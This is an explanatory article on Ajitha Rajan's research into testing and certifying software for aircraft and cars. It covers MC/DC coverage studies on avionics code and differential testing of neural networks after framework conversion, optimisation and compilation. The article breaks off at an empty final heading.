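# Ajitha Rajan on assuring and certifying machine learning in safety-critical systems

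## What certification asks of software, and what Rajan has said about it

Ajitha Rajan is Professor of Software Testing and Verification at the University of Edinburgh and Director of Research in its School of Informatics. She completed her doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 2009 under Mats Heimdahl, with whom she studied how makers of aircraft software judge whether they have tested it enough. Since then she has worked on automated software testing, applied to autonomous vehicles and to the compilers and hardware that run neural networks. She also works on biomedical AI, including methods for explaining what a model has picked up from an X-ray or MRI scan. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophical Transactions A* published a theme issue on AI for safety-critical systems that she edited with the mathematician Desmond Higham.

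A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a car's brakes. Before it goes into service, its maker usually has to persuade someone outside the company that it is safe enough. Most industries have an established way of doing this for conventional software, but it is harder to apply to learned components, such as neural networks, because their behaviour comes from training on data and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Much of Rajan's work bears on what evidence could persuade an outsider that a system with such components is safe enough.

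### How the two main standards work

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the primary document by which the American, European and Canadian aviation authorities approve commercial aerospace systems that depend on software, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misbehaved. The worst outcome determines the software's level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) down to E (failure has no effect on safety). The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E.

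Most of these objectives concern a chain of documents and code. Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements precise enough that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. The developer must be able to trace each link in both directions, from the requirements to the code and back. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

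These coverage rules check the requirements as well as the tests. If some code has not run after all the requirement-based tests have finished, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Cars have ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) presents both ISO 26262 and the aviation standard DO-178 as adaptations of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. That is right for ISO 26262 but less accurate for DO-178, which first appeared in 1982, well before IEC 61508 existed.

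ISO 26262 also begins with hazards, but it scores them. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, and adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a driverless car in a town might fail to brake for someone crossing the road. The injuries could be fatal (3), people cross in front of the car on nearly every trip (4), and nobody is at the wheel to step in (3), so the total is 10, or ASIL D. The rest of the process resembles aviation's, in that the standard recommends methods for each level and engineers trace each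 safety goal down to code and tests.

ISO 26262 also requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case. According to *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), this is an argument that the list of safety requirements leaves nothing out and that the product meets them all, backed by evidence gathered during development. Safety cases are much older than ISO 26262. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) counts six decades of use, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, and stresses that a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe to operate for a specific use in a specific context.

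In a safety case, the developer must explain why their work makes the system safe. A completed list of DO-178C objectives shows that the developer did the prescribed work, but the reason to believe that this work makes an aircraft safe is the standard's long record. To claim in a safety case that a car will stop for pedestrians on dry urban roads in daylight, the developer must argue that the car detects them early enough, that the brakes respond in time and that the car can detect when it has left those conditions, and must give evidence for each claim. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then say which step they reject. This matters a good deal for machine learning, which has no long record of its own.

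### A pedestrian detector in the process

Suppose the car uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. The network takes a camera image and returns a set of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person.

The hazard analysis stays largely the same, since failing to brake is equally dangerous whatever technology processes the camera's images. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a network can miss a man in a dark coat even when its code runs exactly as intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, which ISO issued in full in 2022, covers harm from functions that work as designed but are still not good enough.

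The first difficulty is writing the requirements. "Detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is adequate as a high-level requirement. The low-level version would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels and cover a child in a dinosaur costume, a woman half hidden by a van and a man pushing a bicycle. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 paper by Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, uses the pedestrian as its example of something nobody can completely specify. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues more generally that engineers can write high-level requirements for a network, but that making them concrete enough to count as low-level is very hard. The detector's training set is the closest thing it has to a detailed specification, and no set of examples is complete.

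Tracing requirements to code also fails. Programmers have traditionally written a system's rules themselves, whereas training infers the rules from data, a change that *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) calls "a major shift in software development and certification practices". The detector consists of a short program that multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, together with millions of numbers set by training. No branch in the program corresponds to "pedestrian", and an engineer could retrain it to find traffic lights without changing the source code. Every requirement therefore traces to the whole network rather than to any particular part of it.

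That leaves structural coverage, which the detector achieves easily because its code contains so few decisions that almost any image will run nearly all of it. Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana measured this in *DeepXplore* (2017), an early paper on testing neural networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of each network they examined but strongly activated at most about a third of its neurons. A developer could quickly reach full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the detector behaves at dusk. Coverage has weaknesses in conventional software too, and Rajan's early papers are about one of them.

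These objections apply to fewer systems than people sometimes suggest. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the existing aviation standards and argued that a developer can meet every objective for a low-criticality learned system, given certain assumptions about how the developer builds it. This is possible because level D of DO-178C drops the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage, which are the ones a neural network cannot sensibly meet. A network that reads runway signs might sit at level D if it only offers the pilot a reminder, and at level B if more depends on it. The standards can therefore accommodate machine learning where little is at stake. Our pedestrian detector is at ASIL D, the most demanding automotive level, so the objections apply to it in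 full.

### How standards bodies have responded

ISO's main guidance on AI safety in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by covering what they leave out: how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, how to manage the data that trains and tests it, and how to argue that the result is safe. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO uses when an industry wants guidance before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 treats the pedestrian detector's data set as an engineered product with its own requirements. For example, if the car will drive at night, the developer has to show that the data contain enough people at night.

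ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, addresses functional safety and AI across industries, and the National Academies cite it in their account of the field. It sorts uses of AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards can handle the first. They are not enough for the second, but developers can identify further methods that fill the gap. No such methods are known for the third. The document is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements.

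Aviation has moved in smaller steps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by working with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, on design assurance for neural networks. Their first report, published in 2020, proposed "learning assurance", a process that adds checks on data and training to the usual checks on requirements and code. EASA built guidance on this idea, and the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a human crew and systems that work in a team with one. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026. These proposals did not cover systems that act without human oversight.

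An international working group has meanwhile been writing an industry standard, ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. ANITI, a French research institute, takes part in the group, and its *towards AI-based applications certification* (2023) describes the standard's scope as running from the composition of the data sets through the design of the model to its implementation. The draft includes a process to ensure that the network on the aircraft still computes what the trained network computed, after engineers have converted it for different hardware. Someone who thinks only about accuracy on test images could overlook that requirement. Rajan's later research deals with how such conversions go wrong.

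The most worked-out method for the safety case itself comes from a university. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is guidance that researchers at the University of York first issued in 2021. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present the approach in journal form. It has six stages, and each one produces a piece of the argument along with the evidence for it. Applied to the detector, they run roughly as follows:

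1. Scoping: the developer states what the detector does in the car, where the car will drive and which hazards the detector can contribute to.
2. Requirements: the developer turns "see pedestrians in time" into measurable targets, such as the share of people it must find within a given distance and the number of consecutive frames in which it may miss one.
3. Data: the developer argues that the images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough for those targets.
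4. Learning: the developer justifies the choice of model and the way of training it.
5. Verification: testers try the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: engineers show that the detector still meets its targets once it is inside the car, and that the car copes when the detector errs.

The second stage sets a tolerable error rate instead of defining a pedestrian, which seems to be the only workable course. A rate measured on test images supports a claim about the road only if the images resemble the road, so the case now depends on the third and fifth stages.

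Markus Borg and colleagues have published a full safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a neural network and brakes for pedestrians. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it among earlier work. The case shows that AMLAS can be followed to the end, but SMIRK runs in a simulator, and its designers deliberately kept the driving conditions minimal, which removes much of the difficulty of stage three.

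The rules for certifying machine learning are not settled. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that learned components in safety-critical systems still need new standards, regulations and testing methods. Other sectors are at a similar point. Britain's nuclear regulator has published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a survey of the technology and current international standards by the safety consultancy Adelard.

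### Rajan's own statements

Rajan's Edinburgh research pages, the university's news about her, and her co-editor's account of their theme issue contain no direct statement by her on whether DO-178C or ISO 26262 can accommodate a machine-learned component.

She has discussed certification, though, in papers with colleagues on conventional avionics software. In *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure*, Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues (2008), including Rajan, suspected that MC/DC could be "problematic as a test adequacy criterion" under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, and reported that experiments on five industrial systems confirmed this. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) call their results "concerning, particularly in the context of certification", because a developer can make the required coverage easier to reach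 by rewriting the program, and the tests that then satisfy it find fewer faults. They want organisations to measure MC/DC on a version of the program that makes it hard to achieve, and they leave open whether someone should devise a better measure. Neither paper discusses neural networks.

Rajan has also written in favour of standards for a different reason, the cost of engineering, which has little bearing on what a certificate proves. From 2009 to 2012, the European project CESAR brought together 55 companies and research groups to find cheaper ways of building safety-relevant embedded systems. In the preface to *CESAR*, the book of the project's results, Rajan and Wahl (2013) see "a pressing need for standardization" so that engineers in one industry can reuse tools from another.

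Neither of two University of Edinburgh news items gives Rajan's own view on certification. *Ajitha Rajan awarded Royal Society Industrial Fellowship* (2021) announces a project to assess the safety of perception in autonomous vehicles, including pedestrian detection, but its only quotation from her is about her gratitude and working with industry. *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) says that existing frameworks for certification and assurance "become strained" as autonomous systems grow more capable, but it is about a project led by her colleague Subramanian Ramamoorthy and does not mention her.

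The theme issue comes closest to the present question. In a blog post about it, Higham (2026) distinguishes safety, which he describes as reliable operation according to functional requirements, from security against malicious or accidental disturbance and from robustness to changes in the surroundings or the training data. He also asks what the law can reasonably demand of AI systems. His definition of safety depends on written functional requirements, which a pedestrian detector may not have. This wording is Higham's, though, and we have to look to the experiments for Rajan's own position, beginning with those on aircraft software that had complete requirements and no learned parts.

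## Testing measures for certified software, 2006 to 2016

Many decisions in aircraft software depend on several conditions. A stall warning, for example, might sound if the left or the right sensor detects a stall and the aircraft is in the air. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so a tester can try them all, but ten conditions have 1,024. To satisfy MC/DC, the measure that DO-178C requires at level A, a tester only has to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes about 11 tests for ten conditions.

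Masking occurs when one condition in a program overrides another, so that a test reveals nothing about the overridden condition. For example, an aircraft's stall warning stays off on the ground whatever its sensors detect, so a test on the ground cannot show that the sensors work. Rajan's best-known early result is that the way a program is structured can prevent masking from showing up in coverage figures.

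### The same behaviour written in two ways

Let a mean that the left sensor detects a stall, b that the right sensor does, and c that the aircraft is in the air. A programmer can write the warning in two ways:

```
Split:      e = a or b
            out = e and c

Combined:   out = (a or b) and c
```

The two programs always give the same answer. Rajan's papers call the split form "non-inlined" and the combined form "inlined". Next, we consider the first three tests below.

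| a, b, c | Correct output | Output if someone deletes b |
|---|---|---|
| F, F, T | F | F |
| T, F, T | T | T |
| F, T, F | F | F |
| F, T, T | T | F |

On the split program, MC/DC treats each line as a separate decision. The first line requires a test with neither sensor on, one with only the left on and one with only the right on. The second requires a test with e and c both true, one with only e true and one with only c true. The three tests cover all of these cases, so they satisfy MC/DC.

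The three tests do not satisfy MC/DC on the combined program. To show that b matters, the tester has to turn it on while a is off and c is on, but c is off in the only test with b on, because the aircraft is on the ground. If a programmer deletes b by mistake, the warning no longer responds to the right sensor, yet all three tests still pass. The fourth test completes MC/DC on the combined program and also catches this fault.

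Programmers split expressions for good reasons, such as readability or avoiding repeated calculation, but they can also do it to make coverage easier to achieve. Simulink, a tool in which engineers design control software as diagrams, measures MC/DC one logic gate at a time, which has the same effect as splitting every expression.

Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how much this matters in six civil avionics systems at or near production standard. Three were parts of a display manager, which controls what appears on the cockpit screens, and three belonged to flight guidance, which calculates pitch and roll commands. For each system, they generated tests that achieved all the MC/DC possible on a split version, then ran the same tests on a combined version, where the tests reached between 13.6% and 88.3%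 of the possible coverage. The average shortfall was 29.5 percentage points, but much of that came from one display system consisting almost entirely of Boolean logic. The average for the other five was about 18 points. Two toy examples showed almost no drop, which Rajan and colleagues took as a warning against using toy examples in experiments.

Coverage is useful only if it correlates with finding faults. In 2016 Gay and colleagues therefore repeated the work on four systems from the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and counted faults as well. They planted single faults, such as a swapped operator or a value left over from the previous cycle, and discarded any that could not change the system's behaviour, leaving between 912 and 8,145 per system. For each version of each system they built 100 test suites that satisfied MC/DC and ran them on that same version. The results also depend on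 the test oracle, the means of judging whether a test's output is correct. The medians below are for an oracle that checks only the system's outputs, as testers usually do.

| System | Tests needed, split | Tests needed, combined | Faults found, split | Faults found, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
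| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

For the first system, a developer could satisfy aviation's strictest coverage rule with 27 tests that find about one planted fault in seventy.

Some of the difference comes from running more tests. To measure this, Gay and colleagues cut the suites built on the combined versions to the size of the suites built on the split versions, then ran them all on the split versions. In the first display system, the shortened suites found 25% of the faults, compared with 1.5% for the suites built on the split version and 75% for the full-sized ones. The number of tests mattered more in that system, but in vertical flight guidance the shortened suites kept more than half of the gain.

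These tests were also close to a worst case. The researchers generated them with a tool that leaves every input at its default value unless a coverage rule forces a change. Aircraft developers are supposed to write tests from the requirements instead, and a suite written that way would hardly be as bad as 1.5%. The figure shows how little the rule guarantees, but it is a poor estimate of how well developers test real aircraft.

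### The case for keeping MC/DC

The same results give a reason to keep MC/DC, since on the combined versions, tests that satisfied it found between 68% and 89% of the faults. How developers use the measure also matters. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, including some of Rajan's co-authors, reports that tests generated just to achieve coverage often did worse than random ones, but that using MC/DC to decide when to stop an existing testing effort brought some benefit. A regulator also needs a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and MC/DC does so once people agree which version of the program to measure.

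Rajan and her co-authors would solve that by always measuring a combined version of the code, which a tool can produce so that programmers can keep their readable version. Whalen, Gay and colleagues, working without Rajan, proposed a different solution in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013). Under their measure, a test counts for a condition only if the condition's effect reaches a variable that the oracle checks. In the stall example, the test on the ground would not count for b, however the programmer had laid out the code.

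Testers could instead check more variables. When the oracle checked every internal variable, the tests built on the split version of the first display system found 72% of the faults rather than 1.5%. But someone would have to specify the right value for each of 576 variables at every step, which is rarely practical.

Tests can miss some faults even in a combined program. Control software runs in cycles and often stores a value for the next cycle, so a test can satisfy MC/DC in a single cycle and end before a wrong value reaches any output.

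### Tests from formal requirements

Tests can cover all of a program's code without revealing that the programmer forgot a feature, because a missing feature has no code to cover. In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) therefore proposed measuring how much of the requirements the tests cover.

Their example was a flight guidance system with 293 written requirements. One of them says that if the flight director's cues are off, they must appear when the autopilot engages. Engineers had already translated the requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. With D for "the flight director is on" and P for "the autopilot is engaged", this one becomes:

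G((¬D ∧ ¬P) → X(P → D))

G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step". The formula means that whenever the autopilot and flight director are both off, if the autopilot is engaged at the next step, the flight director is also on at that step.

A tester could technically meet this requirement by never engaging the autopilot. That is enough for the weakest of the three measures in the paper, which asks for one test per requirement. A stronger one, antecedent coverage, asks that the "if" part come true at some point. The strictest, unique first cause (UFC) coverage, applies the idea of MC/DC to the formula: for each condition there must be a run in which that condition alone makes the requirement hold. The rules turn the formula into four test obligations, each describing a run that a test has to produce:

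1. The director is on and the autopilot off, then the autopilot is on and the director off.
2. The autopilot is on and the director off, and both stay that way.
3. Both are off and stay off.
4. Both are off, then both are on.

An engineer would probably write the fourth test first. In the first two, the requirement holds only because of the starting state.

A model checker, a program that explores every state a finite model of the system can reach, then looks for the tests. The researchers give it the claim that no run of the model satisfies a certain obligation. If the claim is false, the checker returns a run that does satisfy it, and that run is the test. Otherwise, the checker proves that no such test exists.

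The 293 requirements produced 887 obligations. The checker found tests for 715 of them and proved that the other 172 were impossible to meet. For each of those 172, some condition in the requirement did not affect whether the requirement held. In many cases the design was stricter than the requirement, but other cases revealed unnoticed weaknesses in the requirements. Engineers had already proved that the model satisfied all 293 requirements, but such a proof does not reveal that a requirement is too weak.

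This is the clearest example in Rajan's research of combining formal methods with testing. The proofs cover only the model, while the tests can also run on the compiled code. On her University of Edinburgh profile, she says she addresses problems in validation and verification "through the use of formal methods" and lists an interest in coverage "for code, design, and requirements - not necessarily in that order".

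The tests were less thorough on the model's internal logic. A suite with one test per requirement achieved 0.3% MC/DC on the model, a suite built for antecedent coverage achieved 24%, and one built for UFC coverage achieved 54%. The main reason was that many requirements used terms such as "independent mode" without defining them, so tests could cover the requirements without exercising the logic behind those terms. When the researchers added a single definition as a separate requirement, they got 13 more tests.

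The 2006 paper did not count faults, but two later ones did. In *Requirements Coverage as an Adequacy Measure for Conformance Testing*, Rajan, Whalen and colleagues (2008) studied a form of differential testing that checks whether code behaves like the model it came from. They expected UFC tests to find more faults than MC/DC tests, but they rejected this hypothesis on three of four avionics systems, even though the developer considered the requirements good. The UFC tests still found some faults that the MC/DC tests missed. Adding them to the best MC/DC suite raised the number of faults found by 4.3% to 10.8% on three systems, and the researchers believed the MC/DC tests had already found every fault on the fourth. Some of that gain may have come from the larger size of the combined suites.

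Staats, Whalen and colleagues, including Rajan, compared the three requirements measures with random testing in a 2010 paper with the same main title as the 2006 one. A measure is of little use if tests that satisfy it find no more faults than random tests of the same total length, and the two weaker measures generally failed that standard. Tests that satisfied UFC coverage found more faults than random tests on three of four systems (88.0% against 81.6%, 85.2% against 82.7%, and 81.5% against 72.2%). On the fourth, part of a display manager, they found 5.4% of faults and random tests found 9.4%.

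This happened because many of that system's requirements were made up of several simple cases, which produced very simple test obligations. Equivalent requirements that merged these cases would have required more demanding tests. UFC coverage therefore depends on how the requirements are written, much as MC/DC depends on how the code is written.

### Similar measures for neural networks

Neural networks have almost no decisions in their code, so several researchers have looked for something else for tests to cover. The criteria closest to MC/DC are in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Sun, Huang and colleagues. A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and in the common design each neuron outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so it is effectively on or off. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in one layer as a decision and the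 neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their basic criterion requires two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches exactly one neuron in the earlier layer and also switches the chosen neuron in the next layer. Three further criteria also count large changes in a neuron's value.

Rajan's papers on MC/DC suggest, though only by inference, that such measures should also depend on structure. For the basic criterion, this follows from the definition. Suppose an engineer copies one neuron in a trained network and halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. The network still gives exactly the same output for every image, but the two neurons now always switch together. No pair of inputs can switch one without the other, so full coverage of single neurons becomes impossible. The definition would let a tester group the two as a single condition, but the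 tester would first have to notice that they switch together.

If b is uncovered in the stall warning, the tester knows that nobody has tried the right sensor. An uncovered neuron usually has no such meaning, so the tester cannot use it to decide which photograph to take next.

The evidence that these measures find faults is weak. Sun and colleagues report that tests guided by their criteria exposed faulty behaviour, but they used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs: pairs of inputs that look the same to a person but get different answers from the network. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that such successes probably come from the search for adversarial examples and have little to do with coverage. On natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors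 it revealed. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, led to fewer defects found and less natural images. Neuron coverage is cruder than the measures of Sun and colleagues, so a stricter measure could do better, but this would need to be checked against random tests of the same size, as it was for UFC coverage.

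The work on requirements carries over more easily, though only to the software around a network. An engineer can write in temporal logic that if the detector reports a person in two consecutive frames, the car starts braking at the next step, although nobody can define a pedestrian that way. A model checker could turn that requirement into tests of the braking logic. Those tests would take the detector's reports as given, so they could not show whether it detects the person.

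## Testing neural networks as they are deployed, 2021 to 2026

Engineers rarely run a neural network on the same software and hardware they used to train it. A team might train a pedestrian detector on a large server and then convert it for the small processor in a car. Rajan's 2021 Royal Society fellowship funded her work on testing such systems with Codeplay, an Edinburgh company that makes compilers for graphics processors and other accelerators. According to the University of Edinburgh, the aim was to build her group's automated testing tool into one of Codeplay's products.

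The fellowship began in March 2022. It appears as "AutoTest", dated 2022–2025, in Rajan's project list at the University of Edinburgh, but neither that list nor the original announcement includes any results. The experiments her group published in those years mostly used general-purpose image classifiers, so they apply to driving only by analogy.

### How a trained network becomes a running program

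The first step is usually to convert the network to another format. PyTorch and TensorFlow are frameworks, libraries for building and running networks, and each stores networks in its own format. To move a network between them, engineers use a converter, often by way of a common exchange format called ONNX. The converter has to carry over the weights (the numbers set by training), the order of operations and various settings. The engineer also has to prepare images in the form the network requires. If a network requires pixel values between −1 and 1 and receives values between 0 and 255, it still returns an answer, but probably a wrong one.

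An optimiser then rewrites the network so that it does less work. Many image networks take a weighted sum of some pixels and then rescale the result with statistics from training. With inputs x, weights w and a constant b, the two steps are:

```
y = w·x + b
z = g(y − m)/s + h
```

Here m and s are a mean and a standard deviation, and training sets g and h. An optimiser can merge the steps into one:

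```
z = (g/s)w·x + g(b − m)/s + h
```

The two versions are algebraically identical, provided the optimiser calculates the new weights correctly.

Finally, a compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular chip. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can matter. In standard single-precision arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A setting called "fast math" lets the compiler reorder sums to save time. Reordering normally changes a network's scores very little, but it can change the answer when two labels have almost equal scores.

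Rajan calls these layers of software and hardware the computational stack. In the abstract of a 2024 seminar, *Can changes in the computational stack affect correctness of Deep Learning Models?*, she says that the effect of changing the stack "is not well understood" and that changing the framework during deployment "can affect upto 72% of the output labels".

### Where the 72% comes from

The figure comes from experiments with DeltaNN, a tool presented in *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023). Rajan is a co-author of the paper, and Nikolaos Louloudakis was her doctoral student. DeltaNN uses differential testing, which means running the same inputs through two versions that should agree and examining the differences. The tool generates variants of a network, runs them all on the same images and compares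 their top-ranked labels. Where two variants disagree, it also compares their weights and the outputs of each layer.

The researchers tried to convert three widely used image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) between every pair of four frameworks, in both directions, for a total of 36 conversions. They ran the converted models on 5,500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also varied the compiler's optimisation level and used four devices, from a server to a mobile-class board.

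In the June 2023 preprint, converting models between frameworks changed up to 72% of labels. The preprint attributes this maximum to converting ResNet101 from TensorFlow to PyTorch in one place and to converting MobileNetV2 from PyTorch to Keras in another. The second is more plausible, since the preprint also reports that conversions between TensorFlow and PyTorch introduced no errors.

The final version of the paper reports a maximum of 100%. In it, 11 conversions crashed, 15 changed some labels and 10 changed none. A follow-up paper, *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), lists the result of each conversion, and the median for the 25 that ran works out at 4.36%. Rajan's "upto 72%" is therefore close to a worst case and far from typical. Large changes were still fairly common, since 10 of the 36 conversions in the preprint changed more than 35% of the labels.

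Changing the device or the optimisation level changed no labels, even with fast math switched on, but it did affect speed. On the mobile board, MobileNetV2 ran 81% slower at the highest optimisation level than at the lowest, which could matter in a car that has to brake within a fixed time.

Three classifiers are too few to show that a compiler's optimisations are safe, because whether testing finds bugs depends heavily on which networks the tester tries. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATest, a tool that generates networks to test a compiler's optimisations. OATest found 29 previously unknown bugs in TVM, the compiler DeltaNN uses, and 22 of them were in optimisations. Under the same conditions, an earlier tool, NNSmith, found five.

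### Tracing and repairing conversion faults

A conversion that changes 72% of labels is unlikely to reach a car, because a handful of test images would expose it, but a smaller change is easier to miss. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) examines the conversion of InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a version of the framework for phones and other small devices. The conversion changed the labels of 240 of the 5,500 images, or 4.36%, the same as the median.

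The converter had altered the weights by 0.0003 on average and 0.011 at most. These small differences built up from layer to layer and changed the label for some images. The original network correctly labelled one photograph a wallaby and another a black grouse, but the converted network labelled them an Italian greyhound and a bee. When the researchers copied the original weights into the converted network, every disagreement disappeared.

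FetaFix, which the group published in 2025, automates this kind of detective work. It looks for six types of fault, in the preparation of the image, the dimensions of the input, the weights, the network's settings, the shapes of its arrays and the order of its operations. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the original and converted networks on the same image and compare their labels.
2. If they disagree, look for differences of the six types.
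3. Apply a repair, such as copying the original weights or changing how the program prepares the image.
4. Run the networks again, and continue until they agree or no repairs are left.

FetaFix repaired 462 of 755 suspected faults and completely fixed 12 of the 15 conversions that had changed labels. It could not repair the 11 conversions that had crashed, because they left no converted network to compare. Many of the largest disagreements came from preparing the images wrongly for the converted network. In such cases the network itself might be intact, so "changing the framework" is a slightly misleading description of the cause, but a car with this fault would still get wrong answers.

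### Faults in device code and in the optimiser

Since the group had found no label changes between devices with DeltaNN, it next planted faults, as Rajan and her colleagues had done with avionics software. *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at a workshop in 2025, describes a tool called MutateNN that compiles a network and makes a small change to the code that will run on the device. It then compares the changed program's results with the original's, and also compares results between devices. The researchers made 21 such changes, of six kinds, to seven image classifiers and ran them on four devices.

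Changes to conditional operators, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", made the devices disagree on up to 90.3% of labels. Some other changes badly damaged the output or crashed the program, but did so on every device. A test on a developer's computer would probably catch these faults, but a faulty condition might show up only on the processor in the car. The researchers planted all of these faults, so the results do not measure how often compilers or programmers introduce them.

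In the most recent study, *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) look for real faults in the optimiser that ONNX's developers distribute. Their tool is also called DiTOX, though Rajan's homepage spells it DiTOS. The optimiser has 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change to a network. DiTOX first applies the default set of passes and compares the optimised network with the original. If the two give different results, or the optimiser crashes, DiTOX applies each pass separately to find the one responsible.

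Louloudakis and Rajan tried this on 130 publicly available models. With the default settings, 12 of them crashed the optimiser or came out unusable, and 34 gave different outputs after optimisation. The researchers traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them new, and reported them all to the developers. One bug was in the pass that merges the two steps shown earlier. It sometimes wrote out the whole formula as extra operations instead of calculating new weights, and several models then gave different labels. The optimiser's existing tests had mostly used toy models, similar to the toy examples that Rajan had warned against in a 2008 study of MC/DC.

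Applying passes one at a time could miss a bug that appears only when two passes interact. DeltaNN's timing results suggest that interactions are worth checking, since no single optimisation explained the large slowdowns.

### Why accuracy can miss these faults

If a detector is 90% accurate on 1,000 images both before and after conversion, each version is wrong on 100 of them. The two versions might agree on every image if they are wrong on the same 100, but they disagree on 200 if their errors don't overlap. In general, if one version makes p errors and the other makes q, they disagree on at least the difference between p and q and, if there are enough images, on as many as p + q. Comparing accuracy gives only the lower limit, which is zero here.

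An average can also hide errors that are concentrated in one class. In the InceptionV3 conversion, the two versions disagreed on about 4% of images overall, but on every image of a Walker hound. A similar fault in a pedestrian detector might affect mainly wheelchair users and barely change the overall score.

The top-ranked label never changed in DiTOX's results, so checking only that label would have missed every difference. For most affected classifiers, the differences lower in the ranking were under 1%, but for one version of ResNet50 they reached 2% among the top five labels and 13% among the top ten. These differences would matter only to a system that uses the lower-ranked labels.

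The results for object detectors are more worrying for a car. After optimisation, YOLOv3 found almost exactly the same objects, with an agreement score of 99.45%, but its boxes overlapped the original ones by only about 85% on average (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). If a car judged distance from the height of a box, and the entire difference were lost height, a person 30 metres away would seem to be about 35 metres away. This example is hypothetical, but Louloudakis and Rajan warn that "even small deviations matter" in safety-critical systems.

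If the safety case claims only an error rate, and the test images represent the road well, the developer can support that claim by measuring the finished program's accuracy on the car's own processor. It then hardly matters whether the original network made different mistakes, unless the developer also wants to reuse evidence about the original, such as a study of how it behaves at dusk or a proof about its outputs.

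Louloudakis and colleagues, including Rajan, wrote in 2023 that there was "no regulation or benchmarking" of how networks perform under different settings of the stack, and urged developers to test this. The draft aviation standard ARP6983 would fill part of that gap. The papers do not set out what a certifier should demand, but one can infer from their results that a safety case should either repeat its tests on the deployed program or show that the earlier evidence still applies.

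### What agreement does not show

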